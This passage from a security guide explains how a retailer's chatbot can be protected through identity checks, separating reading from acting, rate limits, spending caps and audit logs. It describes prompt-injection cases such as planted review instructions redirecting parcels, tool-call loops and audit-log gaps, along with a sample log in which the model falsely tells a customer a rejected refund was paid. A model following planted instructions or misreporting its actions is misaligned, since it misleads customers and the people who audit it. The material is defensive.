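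Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that more than 600 responses led to ten principles, published in October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). The principles also cover consumer uses. As Biometric Update summarises them, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions.

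The retailer's safe design has all four. The customer number from the session provides the delegation. The tool follows least privilege because it has no field for a different payee. The £50 rule is in the refund code, separate from the model's instructions, and that code gives the same answer every time.

The principles are a starting point for further work. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet them and plans a practice guide with working examples. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, but the page for the agent project, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) A supplier that claims its chatbot meets NIST's standard for agent identity is therefore claiming too much.

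MCP has firm rules, but they cover less. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the 28 July revision, requires a server that offers tools to reject any access token intended for another service. The server must also never pass on a token it receives. For example, if the retailer uses an MCP server to reach its courier, that server can't forward the chatbot's token, because the token was meant for the MCP server and not the courier. The server has to obtain a separate token from the courier. The rules recommend short-lived tokens but don't require them.

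Since June 2025, MCP has required each token to be tied to one server, according to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*. The July revision added a check on which authorization server sent a reply, so that an attacker who controls one authorization server can't collect permissions issued by another.

The retailer still has to build the most important check itself. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* notes that per-request authorization, delegation and audit remain outside the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification. In May, tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) described an open request to add token exchange on a user's behalf, and said that companies were improvising this step. An earlier version of the protocol made authorization optional. A company that buys an MCP connector should therefore have the supplier show what happens when a request for one customer's record carries another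 customer's token.

### Separating reading from acting

Any stranger whose text the chatbot reads can still misuse an honest customer's rights. The surest protection is to give that text to a part of the system that can't call tools. The retailer could run two models, or the same model with two sets of instructions. A reading model would receive the product reviews and have no tools, while an acting model would receive the customer's requests and have the tools but never see a review.

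When the customer asks whether a kettle is noisy, the acting model passes the question to the reading model. The server shows the reading model's answer directly to the customer and puts only a placeholder, such as "answer 1", in the history it sends to the acting model. A planted instruction to change the customer's address may mislead the reading model, but that model can't change an address or influence the acting model, which never receives its answer.

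This makes conversation more awkward. If the customer replies, "Is the quieter one in stock?", the acting model can't identify the kettle. The retailer can let the reading model pass on a little information in a fixed format, such as a product number that code checks against the catalogue. An attacker might still make the reading model return the wrong product number, but the number can't contain an instruction to redirect a parcel. The developers have to define such a format for each kind of follow-up question, and every answer about reviews needs at least one more model run, which costs money and adds delay.

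Another design has the acting model choose its steps before the system fetches any outside text. If a customer asks the chatbot to look up a delivery date and email it to her, the model plans one lookup and one email to the address on her account. The server then accepts no other tool call, even if the courier's message contains an instruction to cancel the order. But outside text can still corrupt a permitted step, for example by putting a false date in the email. The design also fails when a later step depends on the text, as in "read the courier's message and do whatever is needed".

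The most restrictive option is a fixed menu. The model reads only the customer's message and picks from a few actions, such as "show my orders" or "start a return", which ordinary web pages carry out. The results never go back to the model, so any instructions they contain can't influence it. Customers lose most of the convenience of a chatbot, but that might not matter to a shop that mainly wants to direct people to the right page.

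None of these designs replaces the identity check, because a customer can still type another customer's order number and the acting model will pass it to the tool. The designs are unnecessary if the chatbot reads no text from strangers.

### Approval by habit

Human approval can stop an action that the code would allow, but only if the person considers it before approving. NIST expects that if agents ask for permission too often, users will click "allow" just to keep the work moving, a problem it calls consent fatigue. It compares this to an attack in which criminals with a stolen password send its owner repeated sign-in requests until she accepts one.

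Staff have the same problem. If 200 customers a day request refunds and an employee needs two minutes to check each request against the delivery record, the work takes nearly seven hours. At ten seconds each, it takes about half an hour, but she has time to do little more than press the button. The shop could let code approve refunds for parcels that the carrier has marked as lost and send her only the rest. It could also occasionally include a fake claim that she should refuse, to measure how often she approves one.

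The retailer should ask customers to confirm only actions that cost money or are hard to undo, such as a change of address, and not simple ones like looking up an order. The page should show both the old and the new address, because a customer who sees only "Confirm change?" may approve a stranger's address without noticing. NIST also mentions letting the user approve a "flight plan" for a whole task, which reduces the number of requests. This suits a holiday booking with several steps, as long as the agent has to ask again if it departs from the plan.

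A manipulated agent could also use the request for approval to ask for a password, because MCP lets an agent ask the user for more information partway through a task. The protocol includes a warning against requesting sensitive information this way. The retailer's confirmation page should contain a button and no free text field, so the customer has nowhere to type a password.

### When a missing check blocks the tool

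A company should not launch a tool that reads private data or changes anything without an identity check outside the model, however low the attack success rate. A low rate shows that the model resisted the attacks testers tried, but the missing check also matters when nobody is attacking. A customer who enters a stranger's order number by mistake could see the stranger's address or redirect the parcel, and nothing in her request would give the model a reason to refuse. In BodySnatcher, the model followed its instructions and the outsider still gained control. The provider may also replace the model with a version that resists attacks less well.

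Call-centre employees can often open any customer's order, with only a script to tell them whom to help. Companies accept that risk because each employee handles a limited number of calls, may notice something odd and can lose her job for misconduct. A chatbot with the same access is riskier because it can serve thousands of people at once, and a trick that works in one conversation will often work in the next. NIST makes a similar point about the speed and scale of agents.

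The requirement is usually easy to meet, because most shops already have the necessary code. If a customer can view her orders on the retailer's website, the website already checks which ones are hers, and the chatbot can send its requests through the same check. The requirement is harder to meet with an old order system that has only one login for all programs. The company can put a small service in front of that system to check that an order belongs to the customer before passing on a request, or it can launch the chatbot without order lookups and give customers a link to the order page.

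Testers can check the tool without using the model. They sign in as one test customer and send the order service a request for another customer's order, then repeat it with no session, an expired token and a token meant for a different service. They should also try to change a field that customers may not edit, such as the price. The service should refuse every request. As with a leaked canary, if even one succeeds, the tool's launch has to be delayed.

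The rule doesn't apply to tools that only read public information, such as opening hours or stock levels. It is harder to apply to customers who order without an account. Many shops let them track a parcel with an order number and a postcode, but both may be on the parcel label, where a neighbour can read them. Those two details may be enough to show a delivery date. Before the chatbot reveals or changes an address, the server should send a code to the phone number or email address on the order and wait for the customer to enter it on a page that the model can't read.

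## What do rate limits protect, and which must exist at launch?

A rate limit caps requests, tokens, tool calls or spending per user or per period. It can restrict how often a customer asks about her order, whereas an identity check only confirms that the order is hers. The retailer needs separate limits to control costs, keep the chatbot available and stop repeated attacks, because a limit that controls costs may do little for the other two.

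### What a request can cost

Companies that rent a model usually pay by the token. In early October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed its Claude Opus 5.5 model at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The input is everything the model reads, not just the customer's message. A short question to the retailer's chatbot might use 3,000 input and 300 output tokens, which cost 1.8 cents. A request with 100,000 input and 8,000 output tokens costs 31 times as much:

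100,000 × $4/1,000,000 + 8,000 × $20/1,000,000 = $0.40 + $0.16 = $0.56

A limit of 60 requests a minute allows 86,400 requests a day. These would cost about $48,000 at 56 cents each, or about $1,600 if they were all short questions. The retailer therefore can't work out its largest possible bill from a limit on requests alone. Even 100,000 tokens is far from the maximum, because the model accepts up to a million at the same price per token. A request with 900,000 input tokens costs $3.60 for the input alone.

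For this model, Anthropic charges a discounted $0.20 per million tokens for text that it has recently processed and stored. If the discount covered all 100,000 input tokens, the day's bill would fall to about $15,600. But an attacker can keep the discount from applying by sending new text each time.

The cost of a conversation also grows faster than its length, because the server resends the whole history with every message. If each exchange adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens the first time, 2,000 the second, and a total of 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 after n exchanges. Without the discount, input costs $0.22 for ten exchanges and $20.20 for a hundred.

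### OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers slow or failed service, "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the victim's pay-per-use bill, and copying a model by collecting its answers. Copying matters mainly to companies that have trained their own model.

In 2026 the entry rose from tenth place to sixth, the largest climb on the list. According to Invicti, OWASP now emphasises that attackers can set off "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses has a general entry for the same imbalance. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 list still recommends a quota on requests from each source, but adds token-based limits, spending caps and circuit breakers. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from the security testing firm Citadelo, explains that these circuit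 breakers limit loops and how far one step can trigger further steps.

The climb in the ranking is weak evidence that such attacks have become more common. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from a company that sells security software, attributes the climb to practitioners' votes, cast as people began to see the costs on their invoices. The case for a spending cap doesn't depend on the ranking, because the price list alone shows how large the bill can get.

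Counting requests works even less well when the chatbot has tools. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can become dozens or hundreds of operations, because of an attacker or an agent stuck in a loop. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (2026), researchers mixed malicious tools with ordinary ones and got models to call tools repeatedly in the name of thoroughness. Token use rose by a factor of 5.5 to 142.4, depending on the model. If cost rose in proportion, the 1.8-cent question would cost up to $2.56.

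tianpan.co's *Token Amplification* (2026) describes research in which the cost rose by up to 658 times while the final answer was still correct. This is a second-hand account on a blog, so the exact figure deserves some caution. If it is right, a tester who read only the answers would have noticed nothing. A retailer that uses only its own tools has less to fear from malicious ones, but a faulty tool that always replies "not ready, try again" could cause a similar loop.

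A thief with a leaked key can run up a large bill by sending requests straight to the model provider, bypassing the chatbot. tianpan.co also reports that a leaked key for Google's Gemini models led to a bill of $82,000 in 48 hours in March 2026. Limits on the company's own server don't affect such requests, so the company also needs a cap on the provider's side.

### Keeping the service available

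Large requests can slow the chatbot for other customers. In research that tianpan.co describes, an attack filled 35% to 74% of the memory that the machines use for conversations in progress, and service for other users got worse by about half. A company that runs its own model doesn't pay a provider by the token, but it still has to limit how much machine time one person can use.

When a company rents its model, the provider limits how many requests it will accept from that company. One customer could use up that allowance and leave none for anyone else, so the company's server should limit how many requests each customer can have in progress at once.

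A spending cap can also shut out honest customers. This happened on websites in Kaya and colleagues' study when the owners ran out of OpenAI credit. A prepaid balance protects the owner from a huge bill, but one visitor can use it up. The retailer needs a budget for each customer well below the total, and a plan for when the total runs out. OWASP's 2025 entry recommends keeping part of the service working under heavy load. The chatbot could, for example, stop using the model and show links to the order page and the returns policy.

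### Repeated attempts

Rate limits also reduce the number of chances an attacker gets. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 20 tries and about 63% in 200. A script that sends ten messages a minute makes 200 tries in 20 minutes.

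The formula is accurate only if every try has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and often that isn't the case. Suppose the 0.5% is an average over 200 wordings, of which one always works and the others never do. An attacker who picks a wording at random and repeats it 200 times still has only a 0.5% chance of success, while one who tries each wording once is certain to succeed. People also learn from refusals and revise their attempts, as the attackers in Guo and colleagues' experiment did, so their later tries may be more likely to work than their first. The formula can therefore overestimate the danger from a script that repeats one prompt and underestimate the danger from a person who keeps trying new ones.

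A daily limit on its own mostly delays an attacker. Someone allowed 20 tries a day reaches 200 in ten days. The limit is much more useful if it triggers a response. For example, the server could suspend an account's tools after several rejected requests and flag the conversation for an employee to review.

An attacker can avoid even that wait by using extra accounts. Ten accounts with 20 tries each give 200 tries in one day. The shop can make accounts harder to collect by requiring a confirmed phone number, or by offering refunds in the chat only to customers who have already received an order. It can also limit requests from one internet address, which is the only option for visitors who haven't signed in. But a whole office or mobile network may share an address, so a tight limit would block innocent people.

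Rate limits can't stop an attack that works on the first try, but they can limit how much data it exposes. If the order lookup doesn't check who owns the order, an attacker needs only one try to get each customer's address. With a limit of 60 lookups a minute, he could collect 86,400 addresses in a day. A limit of 20 lookups a day would reduce that to 20 for each account he uses. The missing check would still block the launch, but the limit also reduces the damage from faults that nobody found in testing.

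### Quarkslab's audit

An audit by the security company Quarkslab shows how unlimited prompting can help an attacker find other flaws. Its testers attacked a client's live system from an ordinary account with few rights. The chatbot had no limit on prompts, so they used a program to send a ready-made set of test prompts and looked through the replies for odd behaviour. One reply led them to a weakness in how the website handled the model's output. They combined it with several other flaws, each modest on its own, and gained control of an administrator's account.

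Quarkslab withheld the client's name and demonstrated the attack on an imitation, a made-up medical assistant. It doesn't report how many prompts its testers sent, so we can't tell from the audit what limit, if any, would have stopped them. A patient attacker might have found the same weakness by hand. Quarkslab mainly recommended treating everything the model writes as untrusted, and its other recommendations concerned the website's settings and access checks. A rate limit would have made the search slower and easier to notice, but it wouldn't have fixed any flaw in the chain.

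### Setting the limits

The retailer can work out its limits from normal use. Suppose an average conversation takes five runs of the model at 1.8 cents each, or 9 cents. An ordinary day of 5,000 conversations then costs $450. The limits below are illustrative.

| What the retailer limits | Example | What the limit prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per customer | 10 a minute | A script that floods the service | A slower script, or several accounts |
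| Tokens per model run | 10,000 in and 1,000 out, or $0.06 at most | One enormous request | Many small requests |
| Model runs per message | 5, or $0.30 at most | An endless loop of tool calls | Many short loops |
| Spending per customer | $1 a day, enough for about 11 conversations | Heavy use by one person | Heavy use through many accounts |
| Total spending | $1,500 a day | An unlimited bill | Using up the budget so that others get no service |
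| Order lookups per customer | 20 a day | Bulk copying from one account | Slow copying, or several accounts |
| Refunds | One per customer a week, and £1,000 a day in total | Large losses from a trick that spreads | Losses up to the total |

The $1 budget also solves the problem of people using a shop's chatbot as a free general assistant, as they did with Amazon's Rufus. An attacker would need more than a thousand accounts to exhaust the total budget on an ordinary day.

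The server has to check a budget before it runs the model. A monthly invoice or a dashboard only shows what the company has already spent. In a comparison of cost-control products, Microsoft notes that those each request passes through can stop a run, while one that works outside that path cannot. It adds that a team's budget in LiteLLM, one of these products, can stop a multi-step loop only if every step uses the team's key. If the retailer's chatbot uses one key for conversations and another for summarising search results, a budget on the first key won't cover the cost of the summaries.

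Simultaneous requests can also get past a careless balance check. Suppose a customer has 6 cents left and sends 50 requests at once, each costing up to 6 cents. If the server checks the balance for every request before subtracting the cost of any, it accepts all 50 and may spend $3. To prevent this, the server should set aside each request's maximum cost before running it, then return whatever the request doesn't use.

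The company also needs a switch that disables one tool while the rest of the chatbot keeps working. If someone posts a refund trick online on a Saturday evening, an employee can turn off refunds, and customers can still ask about deliveries. Without the switch, the company would have to keep losing money or take the whole chatbot offline. The server should reject any call to a disabled tool, including in conversations that are already open. Someone on duty must be allowed to use the switch without waiting for a manager.

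The team can test the limits quickly. It sets the budgets very low in a test system and runs a script that sends many requests at once, then does the same from a second account. It also connects a dummy tool that always returns a message to retry. The server should stop at each limit, and a third account should still get answers until the total budget runs out. Finally, someone turns off the refund tool mid-conversation and checks that the next refund request fails.

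### Which missing limits block a launch

A company should not open a chatbot to the public without a spending cap. The cap can be as high as the company can afford, so a large business that can survive losing $48,000 in a day can set its daily cap there. Without a cap, the company hasn't decided how much it is willing to lose. Overspending can also affect customers, who had no say in the risk, because the chatbot stops serving them when it uses up its budget or the provider's allowance. Adding a cap takes far less work than most other fixes, so there is little reason to launch first and add it later.

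Tools that move money or return personal data also need their own caps before launch. A spending cap on the model doesn't protect the money or the data, because a run that costs less than two cents can issue a £50 refund or reveal a stranger's address. A refund cap is often the only limit on undeserved claims that customers make on their own orders, because those claims pass the identity check.

The argument for a cap is weaker for a lookup tool that has passed its identity tests, since a customer who views her own order 500 times learns nothing new. But criminals steal passwords, and programmers sometimes break a check when they update the software, and in both cases the cap limits how many records leak. Few honest customers need more than 20 lookups a day, so a cap at that level does the shop almost no harm.

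The other limits can often wait until after launch. If the total budget and the tool caps both work, a service with no limit on messages per minute may slow down or use up the day's budget by noon. This is annoying, but staff can add the limit that afternoon. A hospital or bank whose customers rely on the chatbot for urgent help should have per-user limits at launch.

An internal pilot needs fewer limits than a public launch. If 20 named employees test the retailer's chatbot, the shop can ask anyone who overuses it to stop, so one spending cap for the whole pilot is enough, and budgets for each person can come later. The pilot still needs that cap because the chatbot can get stuck in a loop even without an attacker. Tools that reach real orders or pay real refunds also need their own caps, since employees can be curious or dishonest and can make mistakes. The shop can avoid needing those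 caps by giving the pilot invented customers and a refund tool that pays nothing. If anyone with the link can open the chatbot, the shop should treat it as a public launch, even if only 20 people are supposed to have the link.

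## What must be logged, and why can it not wait until after launch?

A daily cap on refunds limits what the retailer can lose to a trick that nobody foresaw. Once the payments stop, staff still have to find out how the trick worked, which customers it affected and whether it could work again. They can learn this only from records the system made at the time, and a transcript of the chat is not enough to answer most of these questions.

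### What a transcript omits

Suppose a customer complains that the chatbot promised her a £38 refund ten days ago and the money never came. The transcript shows the promise, but the payment system has no record of the refund. The model may have made up the refund, called the wrong tool or requested a refund that failed. Each fault needs a different fix, and other customers may be waiting for money too.

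A sufficient audit log records the hidden context, the tool calls, the account the server was acting for, and the requests the refund code rejected, each with a time and a conversation number. A transcript leaves these out because it contains only the visible part of a conversation.

| What the server records | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The exact input to each run of the model, with the role of every message | What did the model read, and which text had the developer's authority? |
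| Each retrieved document, with its author and version | Could a stranger's text have misled the model? |
| Each tool call, with its arguments and result | What did the model request, and what did the other software do? |
| The account, and how the server identified it | For whom did the server act, and how reliable was the identification? |
| Each refusal by other code, with the rule that caused it | Which safeguard stopped the request? |
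| Each confirmation, with the details on the page | What did the customer or employee agree to? |
| The versions of the model, system prompt and tools | Had anything changed, and who else used the same version? |
| The reply as the customer saw it | What did the shop tell her? |

An entry for the disputed refund might look like this:

```
Time:          3 October 2026, 14:02:11
Conversation:  88214, runs 3 and 4 of the model
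Account:       6140, identified by session cookie
Versions:      model of 22 September, system prompt 31, refund tool 7
Input:         full copies stored as 88214-3 and 88214-4
Retrieved:     returns policy, version 12
Tool call:     refund £38.00 on order 9052
Refund code:   REJECTED, earlier refund £20.00 + £38.00 exceeds £50.00
Reply:         "I've refunded £38 to your card."
```

The refund code correctly rejected the request because the customer had already received £20 on this order, but the model then told her that the payment had gone through. The shop can now search for every conversation in which the model reported success after a refund was rejected. It can also have the server write these confirmations from the payment result.

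The server should log the input immediately before sending it to the model. Developers can't reliably rebuild the input afterwards, since someone may have edited a help page or deleted a review that it included. The server should also store the reply, because running the model again on the same input can produce a different answer.

The log should also record how the server identified the user. In the BodySnatcher attack on ServiceNow, the software accepted an email address as proof of identity. A log that named only the impersonated administrator would have led investigators to suspect the wrong person.

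For tools that change something, the server should log the request before carrying it out and add the result afterwards. If the server crashes in between, staff can see from the unfinished entry that a payment may have gone out. If the log stops working, the server should refuse refunds and address changes, though it can keep answering questions about opening hours.

Storage cost is a poor reason to keep less data. A run with 3,300 tokens takes about 13 kilobytes. With five runs per conversation and 5,000 conversations a day, the retailer would store about 330 megabytes a day, or 120 gigabytes a year. That would cost a few dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices.

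An audit log also needs protection from the people it might incriminate. One method gives each entry a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it:

fingerprintₙ = H(entryₙ + fingerprintₙ₋₁)

H is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice any change to the text changes the fingerprint. Someone who alters an old entry must therefore recalculate every later fingerprint. If the shop sends a copy of the latest fingerprint each night to a system that the chatbot's developers can't edit, the recalculated fingerprints won't match that copy. This method detects changes to the log, but not events that the server never recorded.

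### What the plugin dashboards left out

The website plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied recorded far less than this. Eight of them let visitors forge earlier messages, and none of those eight showed any sign of forgery on its dashboard, the page where a website's owner reads past conversations. The dashboards omitted all system messages, real or forged. They also showed the chatbot's original greeting even when an attacker had deleted or replaced it. An owner investigating a strange reply would have seen an innocent question and nothing to explain the answer.

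Fifteen plugins could pass customer reviews and other third-party text to the model, but only two recorded which retrieved text the model received. Without that record, the owner will have difficulty finding and removing an instruction planted in a review.

With three of the eight forgeable plugins, the owner could have found the forged messages in the model provider's logs, which open with the key used to pay for the model. With five of the 13 plugins that didn't record retrieved text, the owner could have found that text in the provider's logs too. With most of the others, the plugin's maker held the account with the provider, so the owner couldn't see those logs. A company that buys a chatbot should ask to see the record of one complete model input before it signs the contract.

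The gaps became more serious as the plugins gained tools. Within three months, more than 100 chatbots on a single plugin had tools, including 42 with tools that the website's owner had defined. Leaked descriptions suggested that these tools could look up orders and recover passwords, among other things. The researchers couldn't see how the owners had built them.

### The Copilot fault

A large supplier's audit log can also have gaps. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's files. When it summarises a file for an employee, the company's audit log should show that Copilot opened the file for that employee. In July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, found that the log lacked this record when he asked Copilot not to include a link to the file. He describes the fault in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft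 Won’t Tell You*, which Pistachio published that August.

An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read confidential files without leaving evidence. According to Korman, it worked on any file the employee could ask about, and it could also happen by accident. He came across it while testing software that relied on the log. He couldn't show a screenshot of an accidental case, though, so he inferred from how easily the fault occurred that most Copilot customers probably have incomplete logs.

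heise's *AI assistant* describes the result as an empty log entry, while Korman says that the log was empty. Either way, an investigator couldn't have learned which file Copilot had read. The trigger suggests that the record depended on the link in the reply. A company that builds its own chatbot can avoid this by having the code that opens a file write the log entry, whatever the model later includes in its answer.

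Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would be out on 17 August. It rated the fault "important" but didn't give it a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because customers didn't have to install anything. He says Microsoft also told him it didn't plan to inform customers. The fix could protect later records, but a company that didn't know about the fault might still use its older logs to rule out a theft. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had reported the same problem a year earlier.

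Copilot Studio, the agent builder that Tenable tested, had a different logging gap. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, tested it for the monitoring company Datadog by changing an agent's settings, waiting 24 hours and looking for the records described in Microsoft's documentation. Four kinds of change left no record. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its sign-in requirement, switched off its conversation log, published the new version and questioned it anonymously, leaving the company with no record of the changes or the conversation.

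Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025, and Datadog confirmed this. In November, two of the four kinds of record were missing again. They were still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog sells software that searches such logs, but anyone with the product can repeat Knowles's test. The repeat failure is a good reason to keep testing a log after launch, even if a supplier maintains it.

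### Which laws require logs

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires logs only for high-risk AI systems. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and major changes, and to monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum fields only for certain biometric systems, so even the developer of a high-risk chatbot has to work out what to record.

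Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the companies that use those systems. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change that period. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

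These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education and credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the logging duty begins on 2 August 2028.

A chatbot that tracks parcels and pays small refunds would normally fall outside these categories. If the retailer also used it to screen job applicants or decide who may buy on credit, that function could be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives practical examples for borderline cases.

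Other laws and rules can already require records, depending on the data and the business:

- **Personal data:** The GDPR doesn't prescribe a log format. It requires security that suits the risk and evidence of compliance. Without a record of whose data went where, the retailer could hardly fill in a breach notification.
- **Health:** In the United States, the security rule under the health privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals, insurers and many of their suppliers to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. Pistachio points out that some companies rely on Microsoft's audit log for this, so the Copilot fault may have left them with gaps they didn't know about.
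- **Payment cards:** The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires companies to log access to card data and keep the logs for at least 12 months. It usually binds shops by contract. It also forbids them to keep a card's security code after the bank has authorised the payment, so the chatbot's log mustn't retain a code that a customer types into the chat.
- **Finance:** EU investment firms must keep electronic communications that are meant to lead to a client's order for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. US securities brokers must keep business communications for at least three years. A chatbot that takes share orders would probably come under such rules, while a shop's delivery chatbot would not.

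Even a complete technical record may leave out what an employee did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough for high-risk work shared by people and AI, because many serious failures come from poor delegation or oversight. The retailer's refunds are not high-risk under the Act, but the argument still applies. If an employee approves a fraudulent claim, the log should show what was on her screen and how long she took. Otherwise, the retailer can't tell whether the screen misled her or she approved the claim out of habit.

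### The danger of keeping private conversations

Logging enough to answer all these questions also creates a large collection of private conversations. In August 2026, researchers found 17.6 million files in an online storage folder that anyone could open. The folder belonged to 302.ai, a Hong Kong service that connects customers to many companies' models. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that it held more than 144,000 chat logs, some with users' home addresses and birth dates. The logs included customer support conversations from a prominent maker of sex dolls.

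The researchers discovered the folder on 2 August, notified 302.ai on 11 August and found it closed on 8 September. They had no evidence that criminals had copied the files. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* notes that nobody outside the company knows how long the folder had been open or who else found it. The doll maker's customers would have been exposed even if its own website had been completely secure, because an intermediary kept copies. The retailer therefore has to know about every copy of its conversations, including any held by the model provider, plugin maker or monitoring service.

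In *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs*, Fowler (2026) found a larger collection of conversations from Sears Home Services, a US repair business. Three databases without passwords held 3.7 million chat transcripts, call recordings and call transcripts. Some recordings ran for up to four hours because customers hadn't hung up and the system kept recording the room. The owner closed the databases a day after Fowler's warning. Fowler writes that only an internal investigation could establish whether anyone else had opened them. Such an investigation would need a record of who had accessed the logs.

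These cases are a strong argument for logging less and protecting the logs better, but a weaker one for keeping no log, because basic access controls would have prevented both exposures. Without a log, the retailer also couldn't tell customers whether a fault in the chatbot had exposed their data. It can reduce the risk of a log being exposed by redacting entries, restricting access and setting deletion dates, but each makes some investigations harder.

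**Redaction** removes or replaces sensitive details before storage. Passwords, session cookies, access tokens and card numbers should never reach the log, because thieves can use them and they aren't needed for an investigation. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* describes an open server at the app maker Vyro AI whose logs included prompts and login tokens. Anyone who found the server could have used the tokens to take over users' accounts.

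Names and addresses are harder to redact from logs because an investigator may need them to prove that one customer's data reached another. The server can use a secret key to replace each address with a code that is always the same for that address. Staff can then see that customer A's address appeared in customer B's chat without reading the address. But the codes won't match if the model misspells or translates the address. Automatic redaction can also remove details that matter, such as the link in a planted instruction or the random code in a canary record.

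**Restricted access** keeps most employees from reading full conversations. Customer service staff might see only a redacted version, while opening the full text requires two people and is itself logged. This slows investigations. If one of the two is away when a leak is discovered on a Friday evening, the company may lose much of its 72 hours for notifying the authority, so it should name deputies. The chatbot also needs to be kept from accessing the logs. Kaya and colleagues found live chatbots that revealed past customer service conversations, and the retailer could cause the same problem by adding old logs to the text its chatbot searches.

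**Deletion dates** limit how much a thief can take at once. If the retailer keeps full conversations for 90 days, the log contains about 450,000 of them. But if a fault is discovered late, the records of how it started may already be deleted. Asana discovered its leak 34 days after the release that apparently caused it, so a 30-day log would have lost the first four days. Short retention also does little against a thief who returns regularly. Vyro AI's server held only two to seven days of logs at a time, but it may have been open for months, and such a thief could have collected all the logs from that period.

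The retailer might keep full conversations for 90 days and the short entries, without the free text, for 13 months. After 90 days, the short entries would still show that the chatbot paid a refund, on which order and for which account, but nobody could establish what text had led the model to request it. When an investigation begins, the company should pause deletion of the relevant records.

### The reconstruction drill

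The simplest way to test whether a log is sufficient is to use it to investigate a simulated attack. One employee attacks a test copy of the chatbot while a program generates ordinary conversations around the attack. Another employee, who knows nothing about the attack, receives a complaint and must work out what happened from the logs alone. The investigator can't be the attacker, because people who already know what happened fill gaps in the record without noticing.

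| What the tester does | What the investigator hears | What the investigator must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves customer A's canary record while signed in as B | "A stranger knows my address" | How B got it, and whether anyone else did |
| Plants a review that makes the chatbot request a new delivery address | A parcel went to the wrong house | Which review caused it, and which other conversations included it |
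| Sends a forged chatbot message that offers a 60% discount | A customer demands the discount | That the chatbot never made the offer |
| Edits the system prompt and switches off part of the log for an hour | Tuesday afternoon's replies were odd | Who made the changes, and when |
| Nothing | A customer says the chatbot promised her £200 | That it made no such promise |

Working safeguards will block some of these attacks, so the tester should run them once with the safeguards on, to see whether the log records the refusals, and once with the relevant safeguard off, to create an incident for the investigator. The false complaint in the last row is as important as the attacks, because the shop can use a log to reject a claim only if it knows the log is complete.

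The team can check that the log is complete by comparing it with other systems' records. The refunds in the log should match those in the payment system in number and total amount, and the number of model runs should match the provider's usage report. Either comparison may reveal events that the server never recorded, the kind of gap the Copilot fault left.

The retailer passes if the investigator produces, within one working day, an account that matches notes the tester sealed beforehand. That leaves enough of the 72-hour period to prepare a notification. If the investigator fails, the team has to find out whether the facts were in the log. If they were, she may need training or a better search tool, and a colleague can repeat the drill with a new attack. If they weren't, the developers must change what the server records.

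After launch, a program can run a small version of this test every day. It signs in to a test account, looks up an order, requests a refund that the code should reject, and checks that both entries appear in the log. This could have detected the return of the Copilot Studio problem within a day or two.

### Why a failed drill stops the launch

Logging needs to be in place at launch, although a manager might reasonably ask to add it a month later because a missing log doesn't expose an address or pay a refund. That delay would work for a feature such as French replies, which customers would just get later, but a log added in the second month contains nothing about the first. Staff can't recreate the missing records by repeating the conversations, because by then the reviewer may have deleted the planted instruction and the provider may have withdrawn the model.

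The company would also have little chance of noticing the other failures. A customer who receives a stranger's address may not complain, and people who collect undeserved refunds won't report them. Unknown faults are most likely to appear in the first month, because thousands of customers will try things that the testers didn't.

Without logs, even a small leak is hard to respond to, because the company can't tell whom it affected. Suppose the retailer learns that its chatbot has been showing some customers other people's addresses for ten days. Staff with a log might find three such conversations and call the people affected. Without one, they would have to treat all 50,000 conversations as possible leaks, and either warn everyone or say nothing to people who may be in danger.

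The retailer should therefore not launch any tool that reads private data or changes anything until its team can reconstruct an attack on that tool. It can still launch the rest of the chatbot. For example, if the team can trace refunds but can't tell which review the model read, the retailer can launch the chatbot without access to reviews. A chatbot that answers questions only from public help pages needs much less logging, because a record of the questions, retrieved passages and replies covers almost everything it can do.

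## How much testing shows that a chatbot passes?

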